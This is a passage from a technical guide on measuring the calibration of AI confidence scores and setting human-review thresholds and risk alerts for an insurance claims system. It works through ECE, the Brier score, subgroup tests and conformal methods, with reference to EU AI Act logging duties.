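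Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a consistency band around the diagonal, which shows how far a perfectly calibrated score's curve would stray by chance with that number of cases. A curve that stays inside the band gives no reason to think the score is miscalibrated. They can instead draw a confidence band around the curve to show where the true accuracy probably lies. Both bands assume that the cases are independent or at least exchangeable, so they would be too narrow if, for example, ten invoices shared one template.

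### Calculating the measures

Let C be the logged confidence and let Y be 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it is not. The score is calibrated if, for every value c that the system logs,

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

The simplest measure is the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. For the travel system this is 0.78 − 0.77 = 0.01, but the gap is small only because overconfidence at 0.90 offsets underconfidence at 0.60. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call a zero overall gap "global balance", which is strictly weaker than calibration. The provider could achieve global balance by subtracting 0.01 from every score, but the scores would still be miscalibrated.

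The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap in each band before averaging, so that opposite errors in different bands cannot cancel. With n cases in total and nₘ cases in band m,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

The travel system's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split this figure into overconfidence, which contributes 0.03 here, and underconfidence, which contributes 0.02. Their sum is the ECE, and their difference is the overall gap of 0.01.

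The Brier score needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A correct decision logged at 0.90 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.60 the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The 1,000 travel claims add up to 170, so the Brier score is 0.17. That number means little alone, but it splits into three parts:

| Part | Formula | Travel system |
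|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy | 0.1771 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | Σₘ (nₘ/n)(accuracyₘ − a)² | 0.0096 |
| Reliability (added) | Σₘ (nₘ/n)(confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ)² | 0.0025 |

Uncertainty is the Brier score the system would get by logging its average accuracy, 0.77, for every claim. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each confidence band differs from that average, and higher is better. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so zero is perfect.

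In weather forecasting, the uncertainty part of the Brier score depends on the weather, but in a decision log it depends on how often the system itself is correct. Once the system is right more than half the time, this part shrinks as accuracy improves. A lower Brier score may therefore come from better decisions rather than better confidence scores. At launch, the main claims system had a Brier score of 0.094, none of which came from miscalibration.

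The split is exact when each band contains a single score. For continuous scores, Dimitriadis and colleagues replace each score with the accuracy that the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm assigns to it and recalculate the Brier score. The drop in the Brier score is the part due to miscalibration. In the travel example, replacing 0.90 with 0.85 and 0.60 with 0.65 lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.1675, which is the same 0.0025.

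An auditor who compares published calibration errors should check which version each one is. Some authors report the average squared gap, which is 0.0025 here, and others report its square root, 0.05.

### How chance inflates the ECE

The ECE averages absolute gaps, which are never negative, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated system whose scores are all close to 0.8 is tested on 200 cases in ten bins of 20, the accuracy in each bin has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.089. The average absolute deviation is about 80% of that, so the measured ECE is about 0.07 although the true value is zero. With 10,000 cases, the measured ECE falls to about 0.01.

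The chance level for such a system depends on both the number of cases and the number of bins:

| Labelled cases | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues found the same effect with realistic scores. They fitted a distribution to an image classifier's confidence scores, simulated perfectly calibrated outcomes, and calculated the ECE for a million samples of 200 cases each. The ECE was systematically large. They also found that testing on few cases overstates calibration error most when the model is perfectly calibrated.

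An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07 from 200 cases in ten bins is no evidence that a provider's confidence scores are miscalibrated, and little evidence that they are calibrated. An ECE of 0.02 from the same test would be suspiciously low, because sampling noise would usually give even perfectly calibrated scores a higher ECE. The provider may have fitted the calibration map to the test cases.

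### How many bins to use

Fewer bins reduce the noise but let opposite errors within a bin cancel. If the tester put all the travel claims in one bin, the ECE would be 0.01. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They also show that for any fixed set of bins there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

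That case is artificial, but they found a milder form of it in practice. They recalibrated an image classifier and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins they estimated the error at about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states more generally that ECE estimates must account for both sampling error and cancellation within bins.

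Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. They also found that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased results than bins of equal width, although 15 equal-width bins were the most common choice in the literature. When a system's scores are mostly high, most cases fall into the top few equal-width bins and the others are nearly empty. If the scores take only a few values, as when a language model outputs confidence in multiples of 5%, each common value can be its own bin. The tester should choose the bins before seeing the results and report them with the ECE, because someone who tries several sets of bins could pick the one that gives the lowest ECE.

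### Corrections for chance

A debiased estimator subtracts the amount that chance is expected to add to the squared gap in each bin. For the travel system, this lowers the average squared gap from 0.0025 to about 0.0021. The correction is small because each bin has hundreds of cases. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases this estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the ordinary estimator needs grows with the number of bins.

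Roelofs and colleagues propose another method, which starts with two bins of equal size and adds more until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. It did better than the debiased estimator for miscalibrated models and worse for perfectly calibrated ones, but testers do not know in advance which kind of model they are testing.

Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without bins. They define it as the improvement that the best possible recalibration would bring. They fit a recalibration function on part of the labelled cases, measure the improvement on the rest, and repeat with the parts rotated. On average, the fitted function can't do better than the best possible one, so the average estimate does not exceed the true error.

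The study compared 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, using simulated outcomes so that the true error was known. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases gave too high an ECE in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for variants of the new method. The ordinary ECE with 15 equal-sized bins was still statistically tied with the standard version of the new method in average accuracy. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases. An insurer with a similar number of labelled claims can reasonably use the ordinary ECE with equal-sized bins, provided it also reports the chance level.

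Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, use neighbouring scores instead of bins. They sort the cases by score, calculate the residual yᵢ − cᵢ for each, and average the products of neighbouring residuals:

rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − cᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₊₁)

If the system is overconfident in some range of scores, neighbouring cases in that range tend to have negative residuals, so the products of their residuals tend to be positive. If the score is calibrated, the products average to zero. The estimate's expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error. The basic formula assumes that no two cases have the same score, so logs with repeated scores need an extended version.

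Chatterjee and Barber also explain why no estimator can be accurate for every possible system, however large the sample. Accuracy could jump up and down between almost equal scores, and no finite set of cases would reveal it. Real systems probably behave more smoothly, but guarantees that hold without any assumptions are weak. With 1,000 cases, the guaranteed 95% margin of error for rankECE is about 0.10 on a squared scale, and the travel system's miscalibration on that scale is 0.0025.

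### Testing whether the gap could be chance

A simple test works with any of these measures. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, describes the steps:

1. Keep the logged scores and draw new outcomes at random, so that a case logged at 0.9 is correct with probability 0.9.
2. Calculate the ECE for these artificial outcomes.
3. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times.
4. Count how often the artificial ECE exceeds the real one. That share is the p-value.

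For the travel system, the artificial ECE averages about 0.014 and would exceed 0.05 only about once in 10,000 repetitions, so the system is almost certainly miscalibrated. The insurer can be confident that the 0.90 scores are too high, but less confident that the 0.60 scores are too low. At 0.90, a calibrated system would have made about 540 correct decisions. The actual 510 is four standard deviations lower, and the 95% interval for accuracy is roughly 0.82 to 0.88. At 0.60, a calibrated system would have made about 240 correct decisions. The actual 260 is only two standard deviations higher, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.60 to 0.70.

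With very large samples, such a test will reject almost any real score, including those whose error is too small to matter. *T-Cal* (2022) extends its calibration test to allow for slight miscalibration, but the allowance shrinks as the sample grows. An insurer that can tolerate an error of 0.02, for example, needs a confidence interval so it can check whether the whole interval lies below 0.02. Resampling the labelled cases shows roughly how much the estimated error varies but does not remove its bias. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds intervals for the square-root version from a debiased estimator, and in its experiments they were valid and more powerful than resampling methods.

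### Calibration is not discrimination

If the main claims system logged 0.88 for every claim, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 88% of its decisions are correct. But the insurer could not use the score to choose which claims to send to a reviewer. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct decisions above wrong ones, and this score would have none.

| Claims system at launch | ECE | Brier score | Resolution | AUROC |
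|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual four scores | 0 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.74 |
| 0.88 for every claim | 0 | 0.106 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Each actual score halved | 0.44 | 0.290 | 0.012 | 0.74 |

AUROC (with ties counting half) depends only on how the scores are ranked, so halving every score in a calibrated set leaves it unchanged, even though the scores are now too low. The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration, so a tester has to split it into components to tell which one is causing a poor result. A test report should give the ECE with either the AUROC or the resolution.

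Calibration and discrimination can diverge in real systems as well, as they did for Zhang, Xiong and Wu's agent score on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Repeating the test by subgroup

A score can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for every kind of case. The main claims system logs 2,500 claims a week at a confidence of 0.85, and 2,125 of them are correct. Suppose 1,500 are dental claims, with 1,395 correct, and 1,000 are physiotherapy claims, with 730 correct. Accuracy is then 93% for dental claims and 73% for physiotherapy claims, but still 85% overall. Physiotherapy claims would account for 270 of the 375 errors, and no reviewer would see any of them because 0.85 is above the threshold.

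Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add a term to the Brier score for this kind of loss. With q for the true probability that a decision is correct, given everything the system knows about the case,

Brier score = miscalibration + grouping loss + remaining uncertainty

where grouping loss is the average variance of q among cases with the same score. If claim type is all that matters in the 0.85 band, the grouping loss there is 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096. No recalibration of the score can reduce it, because any function of the score gives dental and physiotherapy claims the same new value. The system would need a score that takes claim type into account.

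The insurer should therefore choose groupings in advance, such as claim type, region, document language and model version, and repeat the test for each group. For an agent, step number is a natural grouping. Lin and colleagues require calibration at each checkpoint separately, and note that the runs that reach later checkpoints are a shrinking and changing subset of all runs.

Chance again distorts the results when groups are small. With 200 labelled claims in a group, a ten-bin ECE is too noisy to be of much use, but the overall gap is still usable because its standard deviation is only about 0.03 at an accuracy of 80%. An insurer that tests 20 groups at the 5% level should also expect one false alarm, even if every group is calibrated.

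### Finding errors that the score does not reveal

A subgroup test works only if somebody has thought of the right group. Dey and colleagues give an example in which every answer has a confidence of 0.8 and 80% are correct, while the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, yet anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every failure. An insurer would have the same problem if its system misread every treatment length that an invoice gave in hours.

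The average residual, outcome minus confidence, is zero over all the answers. Among the answers with the unit error, it is −0.8. Dey and colleagues built a test that looks for such patterns, as part of a wider method that also covers repairing scores and deciding whether to adopt the repair. It works on fresh labelled cases as follows:

1. The tester chooses features that might be related to errors, such as topic, answer length or a numerical representation of the text, and fixes them before the test.
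2. For each answer, the tester multiplies the residual by the features. If there are several answers to one prompt, the tester averages the results, so that each prompt counts once.
3. The test compares every prompt with every other prompt. Two prompts with similar features and residuals of the same sign raise the test statistic, and residuals of opposite signs lower it.
4. To see what chance would produce, the tester centres the prompts' results on their average, multiplies each by a random number, and recalculates the statistic many times. The test rejects the score if the real statistic is higher than 95% of these values.

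The researchers tried this on simulated data with two equally common subgroups. In one the accuracy was five percentage points above the logged score, and in the other five points below, so the score was calibrated overall. They compared the feature test with a version that used only the score:

| Labelled prompts | Feature test rejects | Score-only test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.7% | 4.9% |
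| 500 | 44.5% | 5.4% |
| 2,000 | 97.9% | 5.8% |

The score-only test rejected about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. This is correct behavior, because the score had no error of the kind it tests for, and more labels would not have changed the result. The score-only test did better when the score itself was distorted and there was no subgroup error. At 500 prompts it rejected 68% of the time, against 56% for the feature test, so an insurer should run both.

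Dey and colleagues also tested recalibrated scores from language models. The feature test rejected the score in all 30 comparisons, and the score-only test rejected it in seven. These tests rely on large-sample approximations, and a more conservative version rejected none, so the count is only suggestive.

A related search split the answers into groups by their features. For one Qwen model, it found a group of 510 answers with an average confidence of 0.92, though only six were correct. Nearly all were about 1,024 tokens long, the maximum that the experiment allowed. The researchers inspected 20 of the long answers, and every one had stopped at the limit before giving a final result. A rule that flags answers of exactly 1,024 tokens picks out almost the same group and needs no labels. An insurer could apply such a rule only if its log recorded the length of each output or the reason it ended.

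The test could find that pattern only because length was one of its features. A test that used only region and claim type would miss an error in reading units of time, unless the error was more common in some regions or claim types. A negative result is also weak evidence when there are few labels. With 100 prompts, the simulated feature test missed the five-point error about seven times out of eight.

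## Setting the threshold and defining a risk-situation alert

Once an insurer knows how far it can trust its confidence scores, it has to decide at which scores to send a claim to a person, and which events should prompt someone to ask whether the system is causing harm. Many logs record both in one alert field, although a low score and a harmful situation can each occur without the other.

### Low confidence and risk are different things

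The amount on a blurred dental invoice could be €13 or €18. The system logs a confidence score of 0.55, and a reviewer asks the dentist for a better copy. Confidence is low, but nobody's health or rights are in danger.

Suppose 200 of the 6,000 claims logged at 0.95 each week come with invoices in Turkish, and the system wrongly refuses 100 of those claims because it misreads a standard phrase. The other 5,800 claims contain 200 errors, so the band still has 300 errors in total, the 5% that a score of 0.95 implies. The score passes an overall calibration test, and none of these claims goes to a reviewer. Yet half the claimants who sent invoices in Turkish lose money the insurer owes them, so the system may well present a risk under Article 79(1).

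Language can affect real scores in a similar way. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 16 African languages. The AUROC of the models' token probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, so confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were wrong. The gap almost disappeared when Grimbly compared the African languages with only the hardest English questions, so the cause may be that the models found the questions harder in those languages. Whatever the cause, a threshold gives people who use those languages less protection.

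*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reported that a confidence threshold, which lets a model decide only when its confidence is high, improves average accuracy but can widen the gaps between groups. Even when accuracy improved for every group, the groups that started with high accuracy improved most.

The log should therefore have one code for a low-confidence alert, which only sends a claim to a reviewer, and another for a risk-situation alert. Claim 48213 needed both alerts.

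### Deriving the threshold from costs

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on four quantities: the calibrated confidence p, the chance r that the reviewer corrects an error, the loss L from an uncorrected error, and the cost c of a review. If the system's decision stands, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If a reviewer checks it, the insurer pays c and still loses L whenever the decision was wrong and the reviewer missed the error, so the expected cost is c + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × L. Review is cheaper when

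(1 − p) × r × L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/(r × L)

With c = €10, L = €50 and r = 1, the threshold is 1 − 10/50 = 0.80. The claims system at launch shows why:

| Logged confidence | Cost of reviewing all | Errors corrected | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | €5,000 | 225 | €11,250 | €6,250 |
| 0.70 | €10,000 | 300 | €15,000 | €5,000 |
| 0.85 | €25,000 | 375 | €18,750 | −€6,250 |
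| 0.95 | €60,000 | 300 | €15,000 | −€45,000 |

The insurer reviews the two lower bands. If each referral counts as a low-confidence alert, there are 1,500 alerts a week, and 525 of them flag decisions that are wrong. Alert precision is therefore 35%, and 44% of the 1,200 errors are caught. The other 675 remain because, at these values of c and L, finding them would cost more than leaving them uncorrected.

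*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when confidence is perfectly calibrated and review always gives the right answer. It also shows that a constant bias in the scores shifts the effective threshold. If every score is 0.10 too high, a threshold of 0.80 works like a true threshold of 0.70, and the system acts on decisions that a person should have checked. The rule needs calibration mainly near the threshold, though. If claims logged at 0.95 were really 90% correct, the insurer would still be right not to review them.

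### Choosing the loss, the review cost and the reviewer's success rate

The cost of a review is the easiest to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplied review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. At €60 an hour, a ten-minute review costs €10 and a four-minute review, like the one for claim 48213, costs €4. The shorter review may correct fewer errors, so the insurer cannot lower c and assume that r stays the same.

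L has to include what the claimant loses, because a wrongly refused claim that nobody appeals saves the insurer money. L should also differ by type of error. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a classifier that predicts whether a river is warm enough to harm salmon. In its main scenario, the loss from a missed warm day is 100 times the cost of a review, and the loss from a false alarm is three times that cost. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" prediction therefore needs review when its confidence is below 0.99, and a "too warm" prediction only when its confidence is below 0.67. If the insurer put the loss from a wrongly refused treatment at €150, its threshold for those refusals would be 0.93. A refusal logged at 0.85 would then go to a reviewer, while a payment logged at 0.85 would still go through.

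High thresholds require very accurate scores. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the risk of error. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31% and had a higher cost, 0.567 review units a day against 0.416. The model had to distinguish error risks just above 1% from those just below, and had only 1,195 training cases to learn from.

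A lower success rate r lowers the threshold, so the rule justifies less review when reviewers are worse, even though better review might be the right remedy. If reviewers correct only 60% of errors, the threshold falls to 0.67, and reviewing the 0.70 band costs €10,000 to avoid a loss of €9,000. Reviewers can also make correct decisions wrong, which r does not count. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, allows for this by using e, the chance that an item is wrong after review, whoever caused the error. Review is then worthwhile when p < 1 − e − c/L. If 5% of reviewed claims end up wrong, the insurer's threshold is 0.75.

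According to Yu and colleagues, review improves accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the system on the cases they receive. Their classifier was 93% accurate on the cases it referred. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 0.927 to 0.913, and those with 95% accuracy raised it to 0.936. The claims system is right on 65% of the 1,500 claims it refers, so its reviewers only need to be right on more than 65% of those claims to improve accuracy.

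Some operators let a language model decide when to ask a person, so the log doesn't record the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a stated accuracy for each prediction and recorded when they escalated. GPT-5-mini's implicit threshold was 53%, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 92%. Telling GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and raising its reasoning effort, increased its share of cost-optimal choices from 65% to 87%. The researchers could measure this only because they had supplied the accuracy. An operator who wants a known threshold should have ordinary software compare the score with a fixed number.

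### A fixed review capacity

An insurer with a fixed number of reviewers can rank the claims and review as many as it has time for. The best ranking is by expected saving, (1 − p) × r × L − c, and the insurer should stop where the saving falls to zero. If r, L and c are the same for every claim, this means ranking by confidence, lowest first, which doesn't require calibrated scores. With time for 1,000 reviews a week, the insurer would check all 500 claims at 0.55 and half of the claims at 0.70, catching about 375 errors.

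Ranking claims by their chance of error is not enough when an error matters more in some claims than in others. A €20 dental bill with a 45% chance of error may deserve less attention than a disability claim with a 15% chance. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a review can fix the error, how much the error matters and what the review costs. To weigh the chance of error against the possible loss, the insurer needs a calibrated probability.

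Limited capacity also changes the cost rule. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of referring a case, c, as dependent on the current state of the review system. When the queue is long, one more referral delays other claimants, so c is higher on busy days.

### A target error rate among unreviewed cases

An insurer may instead cap the error rate among unreviewed decisions. At a threshold of 0.80, 675 of the 8,500 unreviewed claims are wrong, or 7.9%. To reach 5%, the insurer would have to review everything below 0.95, or 4,000 claims a week. It would catch 900 errors, but the total weekly cost of reviews and remaining errors would rise from €48,750 to €55,000.

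This method can work with uncalibrated scores, because the insurer can measure the error rate above each candidate threshold in a labelled sample. However, choosing the most permissive threshold that keeps the sample's error rate within the limit is unreliable, because this tends to select a threshold at which the sample happens to contain few errors. Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated this choice in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, using 200 labelled cases and a 5% limit. The true error rate on new data exceeded 5% in 49 to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

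A safer rule requires an upper confidence limit on the error rate to stay within the target. With the exact (Clopper–Pearson) limit, the error rate never exceeded the target in these simulations, but at the 5% target less than 1% of cases passed without review, even when only one case in ten was an error. The claims system would have the same difficulty. If an insurer labels 500 claims at 0.95 and finds 25 errors, the observed rate is 5% but the one-sided 95% limit is about 7%. Very low targets need large samples. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 independent cases with no errors.

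A confidence limit also holds only for the mix of cases in the sample. When Zhou and Wang tested certified thresholds on simulated groups that were missing from the labelled data, the thresholds overran their target in 9 to 30% of trials. In one test on sounds from faulty machines, nearly all the overruns came from one machine type, valves. Setting a threshold for each known group and applying the strictest one mostly fixed the problem in the simulation, but at a 10% target it cut the share of cases that needed no review from 62% to 2%.

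Poor ranking has a similar effect. Grimbly calculated that a model answering the African-language questions, most confident first, could answer 7.6% of them without exceeding its own English error rate. Recalibration reduced the calibration error but left that share unchanged, because it kept the questions in the same order.

Lonkar recommends fixing the error limit and the review capacity before testing, and treating a system as unfit for automatic decisions if no threshold meets both. The claims system would fail with a 5% limit and capacity for 1,500 reviews. The insurer could hire more reviewers or improve the system, but under Lonkar's rule it may not relax the limit after seeing the errors.

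### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods use past labelled cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, and they do not assume that the scores are calibrated. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, developed a version for systems that keep learning from their reviewers. For a yes-or-no decision it works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable share of wrong final decisions.
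2. Each past case with a reviewer's answer gets an error score from a version of the model trained without that case. The score is the model's confidence if its decision was wrong and zero if it was right, so confident mistakes score highest.
3. The method weights the past cases, because people reviewed some kinds of case more often than others. If the chance of review for each kind is fixed, a case with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times as much as a case that was certain to go to review.
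4. For a new case, the method tests the opposite of the model's decision. It rules the opposite out only if a weighted share of at least 1 − ε/2 of the past error scores lie below the model's present confidence.
5. If the method rules out the opposite, the model's decision stands. Otherwise a person decides. The threshold used in practice adds a margin where the different versions of the model disagree.

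The paper's Theorem 1 states that, at every point in time, the method rules out the true answer with probability at most ε. An automatic decision can be wrong only if the method has ruled out the true answer, and the proof assumes that human decisions are always right. The final decision, whether automatic or human, is therefore wrong with probability at most ε (Corollary 1).

This example applies a simplified version of the method to the insurer, assuming a fixed system and a large random sample of labelled claims. With ε = 10%, a decision stands only if at least 95% of past error scores lie below the new claim's confidence. That share is 97% for a claim at 0.95, so the decision stands, but 93.25% for a claim at 0.85, so a person decides. With ε = 5%, the required share is 97.5% and every claim goes to review, even though letting the decisions in the 0.95 band stand would make only 3% of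 all decisions wrong. The method is this cautious because it halves the tolerance, which allows it to use the same cases for training and calibration.

The guarantee assumes that cases are independent draws from one unchanging source. A new type of policy or a flu epidemic would violate this assumption. The guarantee also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, but Reviewer 17 was wrong about claim 48213.

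The third limit is that the error rate is an average over all cases, including the reviewed ones, which count as correct. In Zhang, Luo and colleagues' test on driving scenarios with a 1% tolerance, people decided 74.6% of cases, and 0.70% of all final decisions were wrong. All of those errors were among the 25.4% of cases that nobody reviewed, so the error rate for unreviewed cases was about 2.8%. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that this rate is harder to guarantee because the number of unreviewed cases is random. A provider who advertises a "guaranteed 1% error rate" should say whether it applies to all cases or only to unreviewed ones.

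The method still reduced the reviewers' workload in the experiments. With a 5% tolerance, it referred 26.6% of driving scenarios for human review, compared with 50.3% for a conformal threshold without learning. However, the experiments used benchmark labels in place of reviewers, and the researchers approximated parts of the calculation that the proof requires to be exact, so the results support the method's efficiency more than its guarantee.

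The four methods give quite different results for the claims system at launch:

| Method | Needed from the score | Reviews per week | Errors caught | Alert precision | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule, threshold 0.80 | Calibration near the threshold | 1,500 | 525 | 35% | 44% |
| Capacity of 1,000 reviews | Ranking, if all claims have the same costs | 1,000 | 375 | 37.5% | 31% |
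| At most 5% errors among unreviewed claims | Ranking and a labelled sample | 4,000 | 900 | 22.5% | 75% |
| Conformal, at most 10% errors among all claims | Ranking and a labelled sample | 4,000 | 900 | 22.5% | 75% |

If the system logged half of each score, the cost rule would send all 10,000 claims to review, but the other three methods would choose the same claims as before.

### Why rare errors lower precision

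Alert precision depends on how common errors are as well as on how good the alert is. If π is the share of decisions that are wrong, s the share of errors that raise an alert and f the share of correct decisions that do, then

alert precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

At launch π is 12%, s is 44% and f is 11%, which gives a precision of 35%. If a better system made only 120 errors in 10,000 claims, with s and f unchanged, the alert would catch about 53 errors among some 1,150 alerts, a precision of 4.6%. Reviewers would open about 22 claims to find one error, at a cost of roughly €220. That would be too much if each error lost €50, but worth spending to find a wrongly refused cancer treatment. Low precision therefore shows that an alert is badly designed only if the loss per error is also small.

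### Alerts on patterns of cases

No threshold on single claims would have caught the Turkish invoices, so the insurer also needs alerts on patterns. It could start with *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). Working with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, the researchers turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into a toolkit of 488 guiding questions for providers of recruitment systems. The questions under Article 12 cover which outputs or patterns count as signs of risk, and which numerical limits trigger a log entry. The researchers don't suggest specific limits and have not yet evaluated the toolkit empirically.

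They give a confidence score below some value x as one example of a trigger for a "risk-presenting" event. On its own, this trigger would treat every low-confidence result as a risk. The claims system would log 78,000 risk events a year, most of them correct decisions, and still miss the Turkish invoices. A confidence threshold better suits another of their questions, in which they ask providers to state and justify the confidence below which results count as unreliable.

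Punzi and colleagues also ask whether the provider logs every borderline decision or only aggregate spikes. The insurer needs the individual records to find the cause of a spike, and it already has them if each log entry includes the score and the threshold. A spike can then trigger the risk-situation alert, which can link to the entries behind it.

To detect error spikes, the insurer could label a random 200 of its unreviewed claims each week. At the launch error rate of 8%, it would expect about 16 errors, and 28 or more would be very unlikely by chance. An alert set at 28 errors would detect a doubling of the error rate in about four weeks out of five, but would usually miss a rise to 10%.

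An alert can compare refusal rates between groups immediately, without any labels. If the system refuses 10% of all claims, it should refuse about 20 of the 200 with Turkish invoices, and an alert set to trigger at 33 refusals would rarely fire by chance. The 100 wrong refusals would trigger it in the first week if the log records the invoice's language. A high refusal rate does not prove the decisions are wrong, because the group may hold policies that cover less.

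**Use outside the validated population.** Punzi and colleagues give the example of a company that screens executives with a system designed to screen engineers. If the insurer's provider tested the system only on adults, a single claim for a child should trigger an alert, whatever its confidence score. The score is a poor substitute for such a rule. When Yu and colleagues applied their classifier to ten new river stations, it was wrong on 34 to 83% of days, but a confidence rule sent only 8 to 36% to review.

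**Shifts in inputs.** Yu and colleagues also measured how far each day's data lay from the training data, and flagged any day that was farther away than 95% of the training days. This check flagged every day at all ten new stations, and it did not require knowing the outcomes. It cannot detect a change that alters the right answer but leaves the inputs looking the same, such as a new policy clause. For the insurer, an alert based on the share of unusual claims is better than an alert for each one. If 5% of claims are unusual in a normal week, a rise to 6% among 10,000 claims would be far more than chance would explain but might not matter, so the insurer should set the trigger at a share that would lead it to act.

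### Routing and deadlines

An alert needs a recipient and a deadline. Punzi and colleagues ask who receives each alert and in what order, by what channel, which criteria call for an immediate alert instead of a periodic report, and what happens next, such as an automatic freeze on new decisions. For the claims system the answers might be:

| Condition | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
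| Low confidence | Score below 0.80 | Claims reviewer | Before the decision goes out |
| Doubtful refusal of treatment | Refusal with a score below 0.80 | Senior reviewer | Same day |
| Outside validated population | One claim for a child | Claims reviewer; weekly count to the provider | Before the decision goes out |
| Gap between groups | 33 refusals in 200 claims | Compliance officer | One working day |
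| Error spike | 28 errors in 200 unreviewed claims | Quality team and provider | Two working days |
| Shift in inputs | Over 10% unusual claims in a week | Engineers | One week |

These deadlines are illustrative, since the Act only requires the deployer to report a suspected risk "without undue delay". Immediate alerts make sense where waiting causes harm that the insurer cannot undo, for example when a patient may abandon treatment after a refusal. An overpaid dental bill can wait for the weekly report.

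If the recipient does not respond in time, the alert should go to the next person on the list. The log should record when the alert fired, who acknowledged it and what they decided. Punzi and colleagues also ask for the time between the first risk flag and any suspension, and for proof that a notice to the authority arrived. An auditor can use those times to judge whether a delay was undue.

### Recording the threshold as a decision

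Besides the time of a change and who ordered it, the log should give the reason for a threshold, because the threshold determines which errors nobody will look for. Punzi and colleagues ask for the reason, and for the old and new versions, whenever a provider modifies a system. A threshold deserves the same treatment, particularly because organisations sometimes move thresholds to suit staffing. The entry at launch could look like this:

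| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.80, version 1; no previous version |
| Applies to | All claims, model version 3.2 |
| Method | Cost rule |
| Values used | c = €10, from review times and wages; L = €50, including the claimant's loss; r = 1, assumed and not yet measured |
| Evidence | Calibration test at launch, with sample size and date |
| Expected each week | 1,500 reviews, 525 errors caught, 675 errors left |
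| Approved by | Name and role |
| Next review | After three months, or at any change of model, score type or calibration map |

Later readers can compare the expected figures with what happened. If the insurer lowered the threshold to 0.65, a new entry would have to state that reviews should fall by 1,000 a week and that 300 more errors would go through. A change to the trigger for any risk-situation alert would need the same kind of entry. Raising the limit for group refusals from 33 to 50 could stop an alert even if the system still treated that group the same way, and without that entry an auditor would see only that the alerts had stopped.

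## How calibration is lost after deployment

A system can lose its calibration after passing a test. The cases may drift, which means that the inputs, the frequency of outcomes, or the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. The provider may also replace the model. Either way, the logged scores can stop matching actual results while looking the same as before.

This happened to Care Assessment Needs, a US Veterans Health Administration (VA) model that estimates how likely each of more than five million veterans is to die or enter hospital within 90 days. The score predicts an event rather than rating a decision, so 20% of patients scored at 0.20 should have the event. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the model's original formula to records from each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared the predictions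 with patients' actual outcomes.

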